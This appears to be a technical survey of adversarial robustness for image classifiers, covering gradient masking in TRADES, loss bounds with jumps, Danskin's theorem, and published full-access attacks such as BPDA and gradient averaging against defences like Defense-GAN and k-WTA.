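Linearisation was 1.6 points more robust than TRADES under the strongest attack. TRADES was slightly more accurate on unaltered images, and a higher β might have made it more robust but less accurate on those images. TRADES's accuracy under attack also varied least with the strength of the attack, although its objective doesn't penalise curvature. On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues couldn't get competitive results with TRADES and left it out of the comparison.

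The released networks are almost equally accurate under AutoAttack, at 53.1% for TRADES and 52.8% for linearisation, although the TRADES figure is for a slightly smaller radius, 0.031 instead of 8/255.

### When TRADES masks its gradients

The TRADES bound contains the true maximum over the ball, but training uses whatever PGD finds. If PGD misses the worst points, the training objective is no longer an upper bound. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen by chance.

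They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 ten times, changing only the random seed, with β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1. They counted a run as masked if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Seven of the ten runs were masked. The table compares one of these with a normal run.

| Run | Unaltered images | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
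|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Masked | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The masked run is more accurate on unaltered images and under PGD, but only half as accurate under AutoAttack. Researchers often keep the version of a network that does best under PGD during training, which favours masked versions.

The number of masked runs out of ten depended strongly on β and the batch size:

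| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 6 and a batch size of 256, no run was masked, although with only ten runs the true rate could still be as high as about a quarter. At β = 3 and a batch size of 128, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 reduced the number of masked runs from ten to zero. On CIFAR-10, with a batch size of 256, one run in six was masked at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. Masking is therefore unlikely to explain the robustness of the original CIFAR-10 network, which used β = 6, and the network's AutoAttack result supports this conclusion.

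To detect masking during training, Li and colleagues use the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If an attack on x ends at x_k, then

FOSC = max over x′ in the ball of (x′ − x_k)·∇ℓ(x_k) = ε·‖∇ℓ(x_k)‖₁ − (x_k − x)·∇ℓ(x_k).

This is how much further the gradient at x_k predicts the loss can rise within the ball. For a single pixel with a radius of 8 and a slope of 0.05, FOSC is 0 if the attack ends at +8 and 0.25 if it ends at +3. A high value after many steps means the attack hasn't converged, which is typical of a jagged loss. In one masked run, FOSC rose sharply from epoch 102 while accuracy under PGD changed only slightly.

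Li and colleagues attribute the masking to the way the penalty compares the same network's predictions on the original and altered images. The attack increases the difference between the two predictions, and training reduces it. The network can reduce the penalty either by becoming robust or by making the loss so uneven that the attack fails. In the masked run, accuracy on attacked training images briefly exceeded accuracy on unaltered ones. The weight gradients of the divergence term spiked when the masking began, while those of the cross-entropy stayed fairly steady.

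The best evidence for this diagnosis comes from changing only the attack used in training. Li and colleagues kept the TRADES penalty but used ordinary PGD, which maximises the loss on the true label, and the overestimation disappeared. Mean accuracy was 24.2% under ten-step PGD and 20.0% under AutoAttack. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by about three points.

Their own remedy is based on runs that had recovered on their own after an unusually large weight update. After each epoch, they compute FOSC on held-out images. If it exceeds a threshold, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, which forces a large update. They also never select the network from an epoch with a high FOSC. With the seeds that had produced masked runs, this raised mean accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in normal runs. A more general smoothing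 method, which trains the network to tolerate small changes to its weights, made matters worse, and all ten runs at β = 3 were masked.

### Adversarially trained models in 2025 and 2026

TRADES is still a standard baseline. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares it with other methods on CIFAR-10, and *Auto-ART* (2026), on automated robustness testing, cites TRADES's gradient masking as a known problem. Li and colleagues note that many newer defences outperform it, though researchers continue to build on it.

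Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, published between 2018 and 2024. The models' mean accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 is 53.4%, almost exactly the score of the original TRADES network. The best model, at 75.28%, combines a very large adversarially trained network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) with a post-training step from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024).

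| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Original TRADES network, 2019 | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Top RobustBench entry in late 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Base network for MeanSparse, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% |

The later networks are much larger, and the 2020 entry used extra training images, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. According to Bunzel, the 98 robust models are also still less accurate on unaltered images than normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture, by 7.6 points on average.

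MeanSparse reintroduces a jump. Before each activation function, it replaces every value close to its channel's mean with the mean itself and leaves other values alone:

output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ α·σ, and a otherwise.

Here, a is the value, μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation over the training set, and α sets the width of the flat region. If μ = 1 and α·σ = 0.5, an input of 1.49 becomes 1, while 1.51 stays as it is. The gradient is zero inside the flat region, where many of the values lie, so Amini and colleagues add the step to a trained network instead of training through it.

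*MeanSparse* acknowledges that its method masks gradients, but reports that it improves robustness to query attacks. An adaptive attack with full knowledge of the added steps lowers accuracy only slightly, and accuracy stays well above the base network's. On normally trained networks, the method doesn't bring the expected improvement. *RobustBench* invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack may overstate robustness. A better attack on MeanSparse could remove the last 1.6 points of the record, but the base network's 73.7% doesn't depend on the added jumps.

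## What a jump in the loss does to bounds and gradient estimates

MeanSparse starts from a network that is already robust, so its results don't isolate the effect of the jumps it adds. An artificial example can isolate that effect if only a single jump separates an image from a wrong answer.

### A threshold in 3,072 dimensions

Take an image x with d = 3,072 values, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and fix a pattern s of plus and minus signs, one for each value. The average perturbation along the pattern is

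a(δ) = (1/d) · Σ_i s_i δ_i,

which lies between −ε and ε if no value changes by more than ε. Let the loss be

ℓ(x+δ) = J if a(δ) ≥ ε/2, and 0 otherwise,

with J large enough that the classifier's answer is then wrong.

This loss is flat on both sides of the threshold, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold itself, where it doesn't exist. PGD moves in the direction of the gradient's sign and therefore stays where it starts. A random start hardly ever helps. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities strays from its mean. If each δ_i is uniform between −ε and ε, it gives

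P( a(δ) ≥ ε/2 ) ≤ exp( −2d(ε/2)² / (2ε)² ) = exp(−d/8) ≈ 10^−167.

Even 100,000 random restarts, the number Mądry and colleagues used, would have at most about a 10^−162 chance of success. Yet a single step along the pattern, δ = εs, reaches twice the threshold. The attacker doesn't need the exact pattern, because a full-size change that follows it on three quarters of the values and opposes it on the rest just reaches the threshold of ε/2.

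The jump does not hinder an attacker who can see a continuous score behind it. Suppose the classifier computes the score ε/2 − a(δ) and misclassifies the input when the score is zero or less. With J = 1, the example is then the 0-1 loss of a linear classifier, and the gradient of the score gives s directly. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a set of lecture slides by Cevher, includes the more general result that a perturbation that maximises the largest lead of any wrong class over the true class also maximises the 0-1 loss.

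Maximising the cross-entropy does not have this property, because a correctly classified input can have a higher cross-entropy than a misclassified one. If there are three classes and the first is the true class, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give a correct prediction with a cross-entropy of 0.92, while probabilities of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.05 give a wrong prediction with a cross-entropy of only 0.80.

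In the harder case, the network has an internal jump, for instance from a sign unit, so none of its outputs has a useful gradient. The example from here on is a network of this kind.

### The linearity bound

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* bounds the change in the loss by |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ, which requires a gradient only at the original image. In the example, this gradient exists and is zero. The gap between the loss and its linear approximation is then the loss itself, so γ = J and the bound permits a rise of 0 + J. The loss does rise by J, so the bound is valid and as tight as possible.

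The difficulty is in computing γ. In the example, the gap has the same zero gradient as the loss, so a PGD search for the largest gap stays at its starting point and returns 0. Using this value in the bound would make the image seem perfectly safe.

Training on the linearity penalty also fails to raise the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a weight τ, currently equal to ε/2. The network becomes robust as soon as τ exceeds ε, because a(δ) can't exceed ε. As a function of τ, the true penalty is λJ up to ε and 0 beyond it. Its slope is zero on both sides, so gradient descent on the penalty won't raise τ, even if the trainer already knows the worst perturbation. If J depends on other weights, a trainer who knows that perturbation can at least reduce the height of the jump. If the measured γ is 0, the penalty provides no gradient for that either.

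Qin and colleagues claim that a small γ is enough by itself, but this depends on the error e(δ) of their quadratic approximation being small. In the example, the logits are constant around x, so the approximation has zero slope and curvature and gives zero loss everywhere in the ball. Past the threshold, the neglected error e(δ) equals the entire loss J.

Many small jumps can make the claim false even if γ is exact. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, which is a loss of 0.11, and the gradient predicts that the loss will rise by 1 by the edge of the ball. If the logits were linear, the cross-entropy would curve upwards to 7.8, and γ would be 6.7. Suppose instead that the logits jump back slightly whenever the loss gets 0.01 above the gradient's linear prediction. Then γ is only 0.01, but the loss still reaches about 1.1 at the edge, where the true class has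 a probability of only one third. For this γ, the formula without the error term limits the slope term to 0.15, but the slope term is 1. The combined effect of the small jumps is in e(δ).

### The TRADES bound

The theorem by Zhang and colleagues also covers scores that jump. In defining the boundary error, they count an image as close to the boundary if some point in its perturbation ball has a score of the opposite sign or zero. This definition works even if the score jumps directly from 1 to −1, where it never equals zero and so has no decision boundary in the usual sense.

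Suppose every image has a threshold like the one in the example, with a score of 1 for the right answer and −1 past the threshold. The natural error is 0 and the robust error is 1. With the hinge loss and λ = 1, the first term of the bound is 0 and the second is the hinge loss at −1, which is 2. The bound therefore holds, since 1 ≤ 2.

The hinge loss at 1 is 0, and a gradient search finds no other value. The computed bound is then 0, which is below the error it is supposed to limit. Starting from a slightly noisy image, as TRADES does, only moves the search to another point where the loss is flat. The convergence measure that Li and colleagues use to detect masking can't reveal the problem, because it is 0 both on a flat loss and after a successful search.

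The true TRADES loss can't jump if the network is continuous. Because the ball is closed and bounded, for any positive η, a small enough change in the weights alters the divergence by at most η at every point of the ball. The largest divergence then also changes by at most η. Liu, Wang and Gao (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*, prove that the TRADES loss and the ordinary adversarial loss are continuous in both the image and the weights. They study a different attack, in which someone alters training images so that models trained on them perform badly, and they use continuity to prove that the game between attacker and trainer has an equilibrium. In one version of the theorem, the attacker's loss may jump, but the trainer's loss must still be continuous.

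The TRADES objective therefore has no jumps for an ordinary ReLU network, but this result doesn't extend to networks with internal jumps. In the example, the adversarial loss as a function of τ falls from J to 0 as τ passes ε.

The maximum of a continuous loss can also be hard to find. Replacing the example's jump with a steep ramp between 0.49ε and 0.5ε makes the loss continuous, but its gradient at the image is still zero. A random start has at most about a 10^−160 chance of landing on the ramp or beyond it. Gradient search can therefore fail without a jump, although a jump guarantees that the local slope carries no information about the loss on the other side.

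### Danskin's theorem and the direction of descent

Adversarial training adjusts the weights to reduce a maximum over perturbations, so it needs the slope of that maximum. Danskin's theorem supplies it under certain conditions. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss with weights θ and perturbation δ, and let F(θ) be its maximum over the ball. If g has a gradient in θ that is continuous in both θ and δ, then F changes in a direction h at the rate

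F′(θ; h) = max over δ* of h·∇_θ g(θ, δ*),

where δ* ranges over all the perturbations that reach the maximum. If there is only one, F has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of g at δ*. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) uses the theorem in this simple form to explain adversarial training, and concedes that it "does not strictly apply" because PGD doesn't solve the inner problem exactly.

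Mądry and colleagues went further, stating a corollary that the negative gradient at any maximiser, if it isn't zero, is a direction of descent for F. They prove that F rises when the weights move along the gradient, and conclude that it must fall when they move the opposite way. That would follow if F were smooth, but F is a maximum, so it can have a kink where it rises in both directions.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) refutes the corollary with a counterexample, which Cevher's slides set out. Let g = θδ, with a single weight θ and δ between −1 and 1. The maximum of g over δ is F(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ reaches the maximum, and picking δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1. A step of length 0.1 against this gradient moves θ to −0.1 and raises F from 0 to 0.1. A shorter step also raises F, so a smaller learning rate doesn't solve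 the problem.

In this case the weight is already at its best value. But the gradient at one maximiser can also mislead the trainer when the weights can still be improved. Suppose two perturbations reach the same maximum loss, and the gradients of the loss with respect to two weights are (1, 2) at one and (1, −2) at the other.

| Change in the weights | Loss at the first perturbation | Loss at the second perturbation | Maximum |
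|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, −0.2), against the first gradient | Falls by 0.5 | Rises by 0.3 | Rises by 0.3 |
| (−0.1, 0) | Falls by 0.1 | Falls by 0.1 | Falls by 0.1 |

Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which looks for a direction like the one in the second row. The set of maximisers can be infinite, so DDi approximates the steepest descent direction from a finite number of them, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024).

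In practice, the loss often seems to have several maximisers. Cevher shows that PGD runs from different starting points end at clearly separate perturbations with similar, high losses. PGD is a search, so these perturbations may not be exact maximisers, but they suggest that trainers can't assume the maximiser is unique.

The practical harm is less clear. On CIFAR-10, DDi initially increased robustness faster than PGD training in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the values inside a network. PGD training still did better in networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that current theory can't explain why. Because the corollary is false, it can't prove that adversarial training makes progress at each step, but the measured robustness of the trained networks doesn't depend on that proof.

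The corollary does not apply to the threshold example, because it excludes a zero gradient and the gradient in τ is zero at every perturbation where it exists, including the worst one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of Danskin's theorem that permits kinks but not jumps. It requires a locally Lipschitz loss, which means that near any point the loss changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. According to the same work, even when this condition holds, a perturbation short of the maximum can give a zero direction, which stops training.

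Mądry and colleagues also argue that the points where a ReLU network's gradient is discontinuous have measure zero, so training will never land on them exactly. This argument works for kinks but not for jumps. The change in a continuous, piecewise smooth loss along a path equals its slope added up over the path, and a few kinks contribute nothing to this sum. The threshold in the example also has measure zero, but the slope adds up to 0 while the loss rises by J, because the entire change happens at the jump.

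The other argument covers searches that end at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues restrict the ball to a smaller region where that maximum is the highest point, and apply the theorem there. On a flat loss, every point is a local maximum, so a trainer who followed this argument would be working on a region that contains no adversarial examples, while εs lay outside it.

### Averaging over noise

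Averaging over random noise turns a jump into a slope. Shrink the image to a single value x, with a loss of 1 from a threshold t upwards and 0 below it. If Z is a standard Gaussian variable and the noise has standard deviation σ, the average loss is the probability of reaching the threshold:

E[ f(x + σZ) ] = P( x + σZ ≥ t ) = Φ( (x − t)/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This function is smooth. At a distance of 0.5σ below the threshold, it equals 0.31 and has a slope of 0.352/σ, so an attacker who could measure the slope would know to increase x.

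Averaging sampled gradients doesn't recover the gradient of the averaged loss. Each draw of x + σZ lands on a flat part of the loss, so each sampled gradient is 0, and so is their mean. EOT replaces the gradient of an average with an average of gradients, so it fails here however many draws the attacker takes.

With σ = 1 and the same noise draws at x and x + 0.01, the small shift carries the value over the threshold in about 0.35% of draws. In those draws the loss rises by 1 over a distance of 0.01, a slope of 100, so the average slope over all draws is about 0.35. With a shift of 0.001, a tenth as many draws cross, but each contributes a slope of 1,000, so the average hardly changes. A sampled gradient shrinks the shift to zero within each draw, before averaging, so these rare large slopes disappear. If the loss has a Lipschitz bound, the slopes can't become arbitrarily large, and the gradient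 of the average equals the average of the gradients.

An estimator that uses only values of the loss avoids the problem. Write the average as an integral over the noisy value u:

E[ f(x + σZ) ] = ∫ f(u) · p(u − x) du,

where p is the Gaussian density with standard deviation σ. The variable x now appears only in p, which is smooth, so f needs no derivative. Differentiating p multiplies it by (u − x)/σ², which equals Z/σ. The slope is therefore

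E[ f(x + σZ) · Z ] / σ.

The attacker draws Z, multiplies the loss at x + σZ by Z/σ, and averages the products over many draws. If four draws are −1.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5 and the threshold is 0.5σ away, only the last two reach it. The estimate is (0.8 + 1.5)/(4σ), or 0.58/σ, which already has the right sign. A single product has a standard deviation of 0.60/σ, so 100 draws give a standard error of 0.06/σ, small enough to distinguish the expected value of 0.352/σ from zero.

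The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards in a simulator whose outputs may jump. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) uses a step function to show that averaged gradients can be biased, and proves that the value-only estimator is unbiased under mild conditions, even with jumps. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) adds that the value-only estimator often has high variance, so it can need many more samples.

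In the image with 3,072 values, independent noise of standard deviation σ on each value gives a(δ) a standard deviation of only σ/√d, or about σ/55. With σ = ε, the threshold is almost 28 of these standard deviations away, and a draw crosses it with a probability below 10^−168. The estimator is still unbiased, but its variance matters more, because in practice every draw returns 0. To bring the threshold within half a standard deviation, σ would have to be about 55ε. For ε = 8/255 that is 1.7 times the full range from black to white, and noise that strong would hide the picture. The one-value calculation therefore applies only once the attacker is already close to the jump, or knows enough about the pattern to choose noise that follows it.

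### Noise in the weights

Jumps in the loss as the weights change can be treated the same way. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) studies certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss found by an attack. Some of the tightest bounds are discontinuous in the weights. DeepPoly, for example, encloses each ReLU between straight lines and switches abruptly from one lower line to another as the weights change.

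Their example is a single neuron, ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1. DeepPoly's lower bound on its output is w if w is positive and 1 otherwise. Suppose the trainer wants to minimise this bound, starts at w = 0.5 and takes steps of 0.2 times the slope. The last two columns of the table below show the effect of adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to the weight.

| w | Bound | Slope of the bound | True slope of the smoothed bound | Average of sampled slopes |
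|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.58 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 0 | −0.36 | 0.42 |

Ordinary gradient descent crosses the jump at 0 and gets stuck on the far side, where the bound is higher than at the start. The true slope of the smoothed bound changes sign at about w = 0.26, so descent on it stops before the jump. The average of sampled slopes is positive in every row, so following it keeps decreasing w. This average has the wrong sign at w = 0.1 and w = −0.1, which is worse than the zero gradient of the threshold example because the trainer has no indication of a problem.

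Balauca and colleagues prove that Gaussian smoothing makes any loss infinitely differentiable, provided the loss doesn't grow too fast. The amount of noise still matters. On a small convolutional network, noise with a standard deviation of 10^−6 left a poor local minimum in place, 5·10^−5 removed it, and 5·10^−4 flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum also vanished.

They trained networks both with a value-only method and with one that uses gradients on the smoothed loss. In one comparison with DeepPoly, certified accuracy was 90.0% with ordinary gradients, 91.5% with the value-only method and 91.9% with the smoothed gradient method. The smoothed gradient method was also up to 40 times faster than the value-only one. Its success suggests that bias at the jumps was not the main obstacle in these networks, perhaps because smoothing also helps with sharp local minima.

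### Queries and Lipschitz bounds

Testing more points can't rule out adversarial examples for a classifier whose loss may jump anywhere. Suppose a tester checks N perturbed images, choosing each one based on the earlier answers, and every answer is right. A second classifier could give the same answers at those N points and a wrong one in a tiny region that contains none of them. The tester would choose the same images for it and get the same answers, so the test can't distinguish the two classifiers.

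Choosing the points at random doesn't change this. If we divide the ball into M separate regions, where M can be as large as we like, N queries fall in at most N of them. Some region therefore has at most an N/M chance of receiving a query, and the adversarial example may be in that region.

A stored image can be changed in only finitely many ways, so a tester could in principle try them all, but a CIFAR-10 image has up to about 10^3780 possible changes within a radius of 8/255.

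If a Lipschitz bound L is known, one query can guarantee the answer throughout a region around the tested point, without a search. Suppose the true class leads every other class by at least m at that point, and no such lead can change by more than L times the ℓ∞ distance moved. The answer then stays right at every distance below m/L. In the two-pixel example, the lead was 0.08a − 0.04b − 4.2, so L is 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12. The lead of 0.6 at (120, 120) guarantees the answer for all changes smaller than 5 per pixel, which is consistent with the attack succeeding at a change of 6.

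If one query isn't enough, the number of queries needed rises steeply with the number of pixels. When each query covers a cube half as wide as the perturbation ball, a tester needs 2^3072, or about 10^925, queries to cover the ball. A Lipschitz bound is thus mainly useful when it is small enough for a single query to cover the whole ball. It also has to come from a proof about the network, because a value of L estimated from sampled slopes would be 0 in the threshold example, even though no finite L is valid across a jump in the lead.

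The query argument applies to testers who see only the classifier's answers. In the threshold example, the signs s are part of the network's weights, so anyone who can read the weights can write down the adversarial perturbation without a gradient or a search.

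## Attacks with full access on defences that offer no useful gradient

An attacker who can read a network's weights doesn't have to follow the network's own gradient. The attacker can instead use the gradient of a similar but smooth function, search over different variables, or average over many nearby images. Athalye and colleagues used the first two methods in 2018 to break most of the defences they examined, and later researchers used the third against k-WTA.

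### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose papers claimed robustness to full-access attacks without proof. They excluded two defences with proofs and one whose paper claimed robustness only to black-box attacks. Seven of the nine had obfuscated gradients. The ℓ∞ radius is 0.031 unless the table gives another value.

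| Defence | What it does to the image or the network | Data | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from clean patches | ImageNet, ℓ2 limit | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from distances to neighbouring images | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
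| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image to a more probable one nearby | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the closest output of an image generator | MNIST, ℓ2 limit | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Nothing | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
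| Cascade adversarial training | Nothing | CIFAR-10, radius 0.015 | 15% |

The figures for the first seven defences are for each one alone, although some designers also combined theirs with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues consider the first six completely broken and Defense-GAN partly broken. They found no obfuscated gradients in the last two, and couldn't reduce their accuracy below what the designers had claimed.

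The detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality looks up an image's nearest neighbours, and attacks that relied on its gradient got stuck. Athalye and colleagues used a very simple attack instead. They ignored the detector and made images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of these as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. Its designers had offered it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence.

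### A smooth stand-in for the backward pass

When a defence has a step with no useful derivative, an attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA replaces that step with a smooth stand-in only during the backward pass, which multiplies the slopes of the layers together. The forward pass, which computes the output of every layer, still runs the real defence.

The easiest case is a preprocessing step g that returns an image close to its input, such as rounding or compression. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, is then a good stand-in. Its slope is 1, so

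∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

Suppose the two-pixel classifier from the first section rounds each pixel to the nearest ten before computing its score. Its true gradient is zero, so PGD never leaves the starting point. With BPDA, the attacker uses the slopes of the score with respect to the rounded pixels and learns from them that darkening a and brightening b will help.

| Step | Pixels (a, b) | After rounding | Lead of the true class |
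|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120, 120 | 120, 120 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 118, 122 | 120, 120 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 116, 124 | 120, 120 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 114, 126 | 110, 130 | −0.60 |

The first two steps achieve nothing visible, but the attack keeps going in the same direction and the third step succeeds.

PGD can tolerate quite inaccurate gradients from the stand-in, because it uses only their signs. Suppose all 3,072 values of an image matter equally and the stand-in gives the right sign for 60% of them. Each step then achieves 60% − 40% = 20% of the best possible rise in the loss. If the errors fall on the same pixels every time, the attack never gets beyond 20%. Errors that fall on different pixels at each step partly cancel out, and the attack settles at slightly more than half of the best possible rise with steps of 2 in a ball of radius 8. A stand-in is therefore useful as long as its errors are not too systematic.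 Athalye and colleagues found that BPDA often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients.

They also found that the forward pass has to use the real defence. When they used the stand-in for both passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times weaker against thermometer encoding. The attacker needs to know what the defence actually turns the altered image into, and only the real forward pass provides this.

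Thermometer encoding shows how much a weak attack can overstate a defence's robustness. With ten levels, the encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. The attack its designers built for these discrete values left the model with 50% accuracy. An attack using BPDA, which replaced each step from 0 to 1 with a ramp, reduced accuracy to 1% at half the perturbation radius.

The designers had also trained the encoded network on examples from their own attack, and reported 80% accuracy. Under BPDA this fell to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training without the encoding. The network had learned to resist an attack that was too weak to find its worst adversarial examples. Examples made for a different network had already reduced its accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign.

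### Changing the variables of the search

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN process each image in a long loop, so the gradient can vanish or explode on its way back through all the passes. Reparameterisation avoids the loop. If g is the loop and f the classifier, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs the loop leaves unchanged:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z.

The attacker then searches over z instead of x. The defence classifies h(z) exactly as f would without the loop, so the gradient only has to pass through f and h.

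For Defense-GAN, the natural choice of h is the defence's own image generator G, which turns a list of numbers z into an image. Athalye and colleagues minimised

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where the first term keeps the generated image close to the original, ℓ is low when the classifier is wrong, and c balances the two. After 50,000 steps, which took less than a minute per image, the search always succeeded. The average change was 0.0027 on their normalised ℓ2 scale, compared with 0.0019 for the classifier without a defence. If Defense-GAN always found the closest generated image, it would leave these adversarial examples as they are and misclassify them.

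The real Defense-GAN finds the closest generated image only approximately, so it moved the adversarial examples to other generated images and the attack failed. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which succeeded on 45% of images, leaving the 55% accuracy shown in the table. The remaining accuracy therefore seems to come from an imperfection in the projection, not from the idea behind the defence. For PixelDefend, BPDA with the identity function was enough to reduce accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%.

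### Averaging over 20,000 neighbours of an image

Xiao and colleagues designed k-WTA, which keeps only the largest values in each layer, with full-access attacks in mind. They argued that attackers could not usefully replace it with a smooth approximation. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) included it among the thirteen defences they attacked in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* because it was designed to make the gradient useless. They broke all thirteen, although nearly all the designers had already tested their defences against adaptive attacks.

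The attackers first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted how far the true class's score exceeded the next highest score as the image moved in a random direction. This difference stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again, all within a change of 0.1% to the image, so a gradient describes only one tiny plateau.

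Tramèr and colleagues therefore estimated the direction from a much larger region. At each step they used 20,000 points, made by pairing Gaussian perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255 with their opposites. In their description, the attack estimates the slope from differences between loss values, much like the value-only estimator in the previous section. It takes the direction of higher loss from each pair, weights it by the difference in loss, and adds up the results. The formula in their paper, however, adds up the gradients at the sampled points, which is a different calculation because gradients leave out the jumps. A k-WTA network has slopes between its jumps, so either version could find a useful direction.

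Random noise failed to find the threshold in the previous section because there was only one jump, and almost no draws went in its direction. A k-WTA network has jumps on all sides of an input, so nearly every draw crosses some of them, and averaging their effects shows which way the loss rises.

After 100 steps, accuracy had fallen almost to zero.

| Training of the k-WTA network | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy under the averaging attack |
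|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 50.0% | 0.16% |

An adversarially trained ReLU network had kept 43.6% accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' own tests. Like thermometer encoding, k-WTA had therefore made adversarial training much less effective, probably for the same reason: the PGD attack used in training could not find the adversarial examples the network needed to learn from.

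The result also shows why the transfer test by Xiao and colleagues was poor evidence against gradient masking. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of about 50% accuracy. Their own attack doesn't need a smooth stand-in for k-WTA, and they leave the question of whether one exists as an exercise for readers.

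### Borrowing the gradient of another network

An attacker can also avoid using a defence's gradient by training a separate substitute network. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine defences this way, including k-WTA without adversarial training. Neither of their two attackers had access to the defence's weights. The weaker one trained the substitute on the original training data, while the stronger one trained it on the defence's outputs for queried inputs to make the two networks behave more alike. They deliberately left out attacks that rely on queries alone.

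On CIFAR-10, using a version of PGD with momentum, the weaker attacker reduced accuracy to 38.4% on an undefended network and 38.5% on k-WTA. An attacker who could query the defence but had only 1% of the training data reduced it to 79.3% and 77.5% respectively. Across all the attackers, k-WTA did about as well as no defence or slightly worse. The slightly worse results may be due to its accuracy on unaltered images, which was five points lower than the undefended network's. Mahmood and colleagues attribute that gap to differences between the two software packages they used.

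In these attacks, k-WTA's jumps gave no extra protection against an attacker who used the gradient of an ordinary ReLU network. The attacks were far weaker than the averaging attack, and they don't show that k-WTA is easy to break without its weights.

### Smoothing the loss in any gradient attack

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, turned averaging over nearby images into an addition to standard attacks. They apply Gaussian smoothing to the input, which mathematicians call the Weierstrass transform. In the version built on PGD, each step goes as follows:

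1. Draw 16 noisy copies of the current altered image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each copy. If the defence is random, do this for 16 random draws per copy.
3. Average all the gradients.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction of the average's sign, and project the result back into the ball.

The noise level needs tuning. If it is too low, all the copies lie on the same plateau, and if it is too high, they no longer resemble the image. Eustratiadis and colleagues settled on a standard deviation of 0.05 for all their experiments.

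Averaging gradients over nearby points works on both deterministic and random defences because both can have a rough loss surface. Expectation over transformation (EOT) has no effect on a deterministic defence because the gradient at a given point is always the same.

Eustratiadis and colleagues attacked four defences that add random noise inside the network and two deterministic defences. The table shows accuracy under PGD with 100 steps at a radius of 8/255, with and without smoothing added to the attack.

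| Defence | Type | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric noise injection | Random | 31.4% → 13.7% | 10.1% → 9.4% |
| Learn2Perturb | Random | 20.5% → 18.2% | 18.4% → 10.3% |
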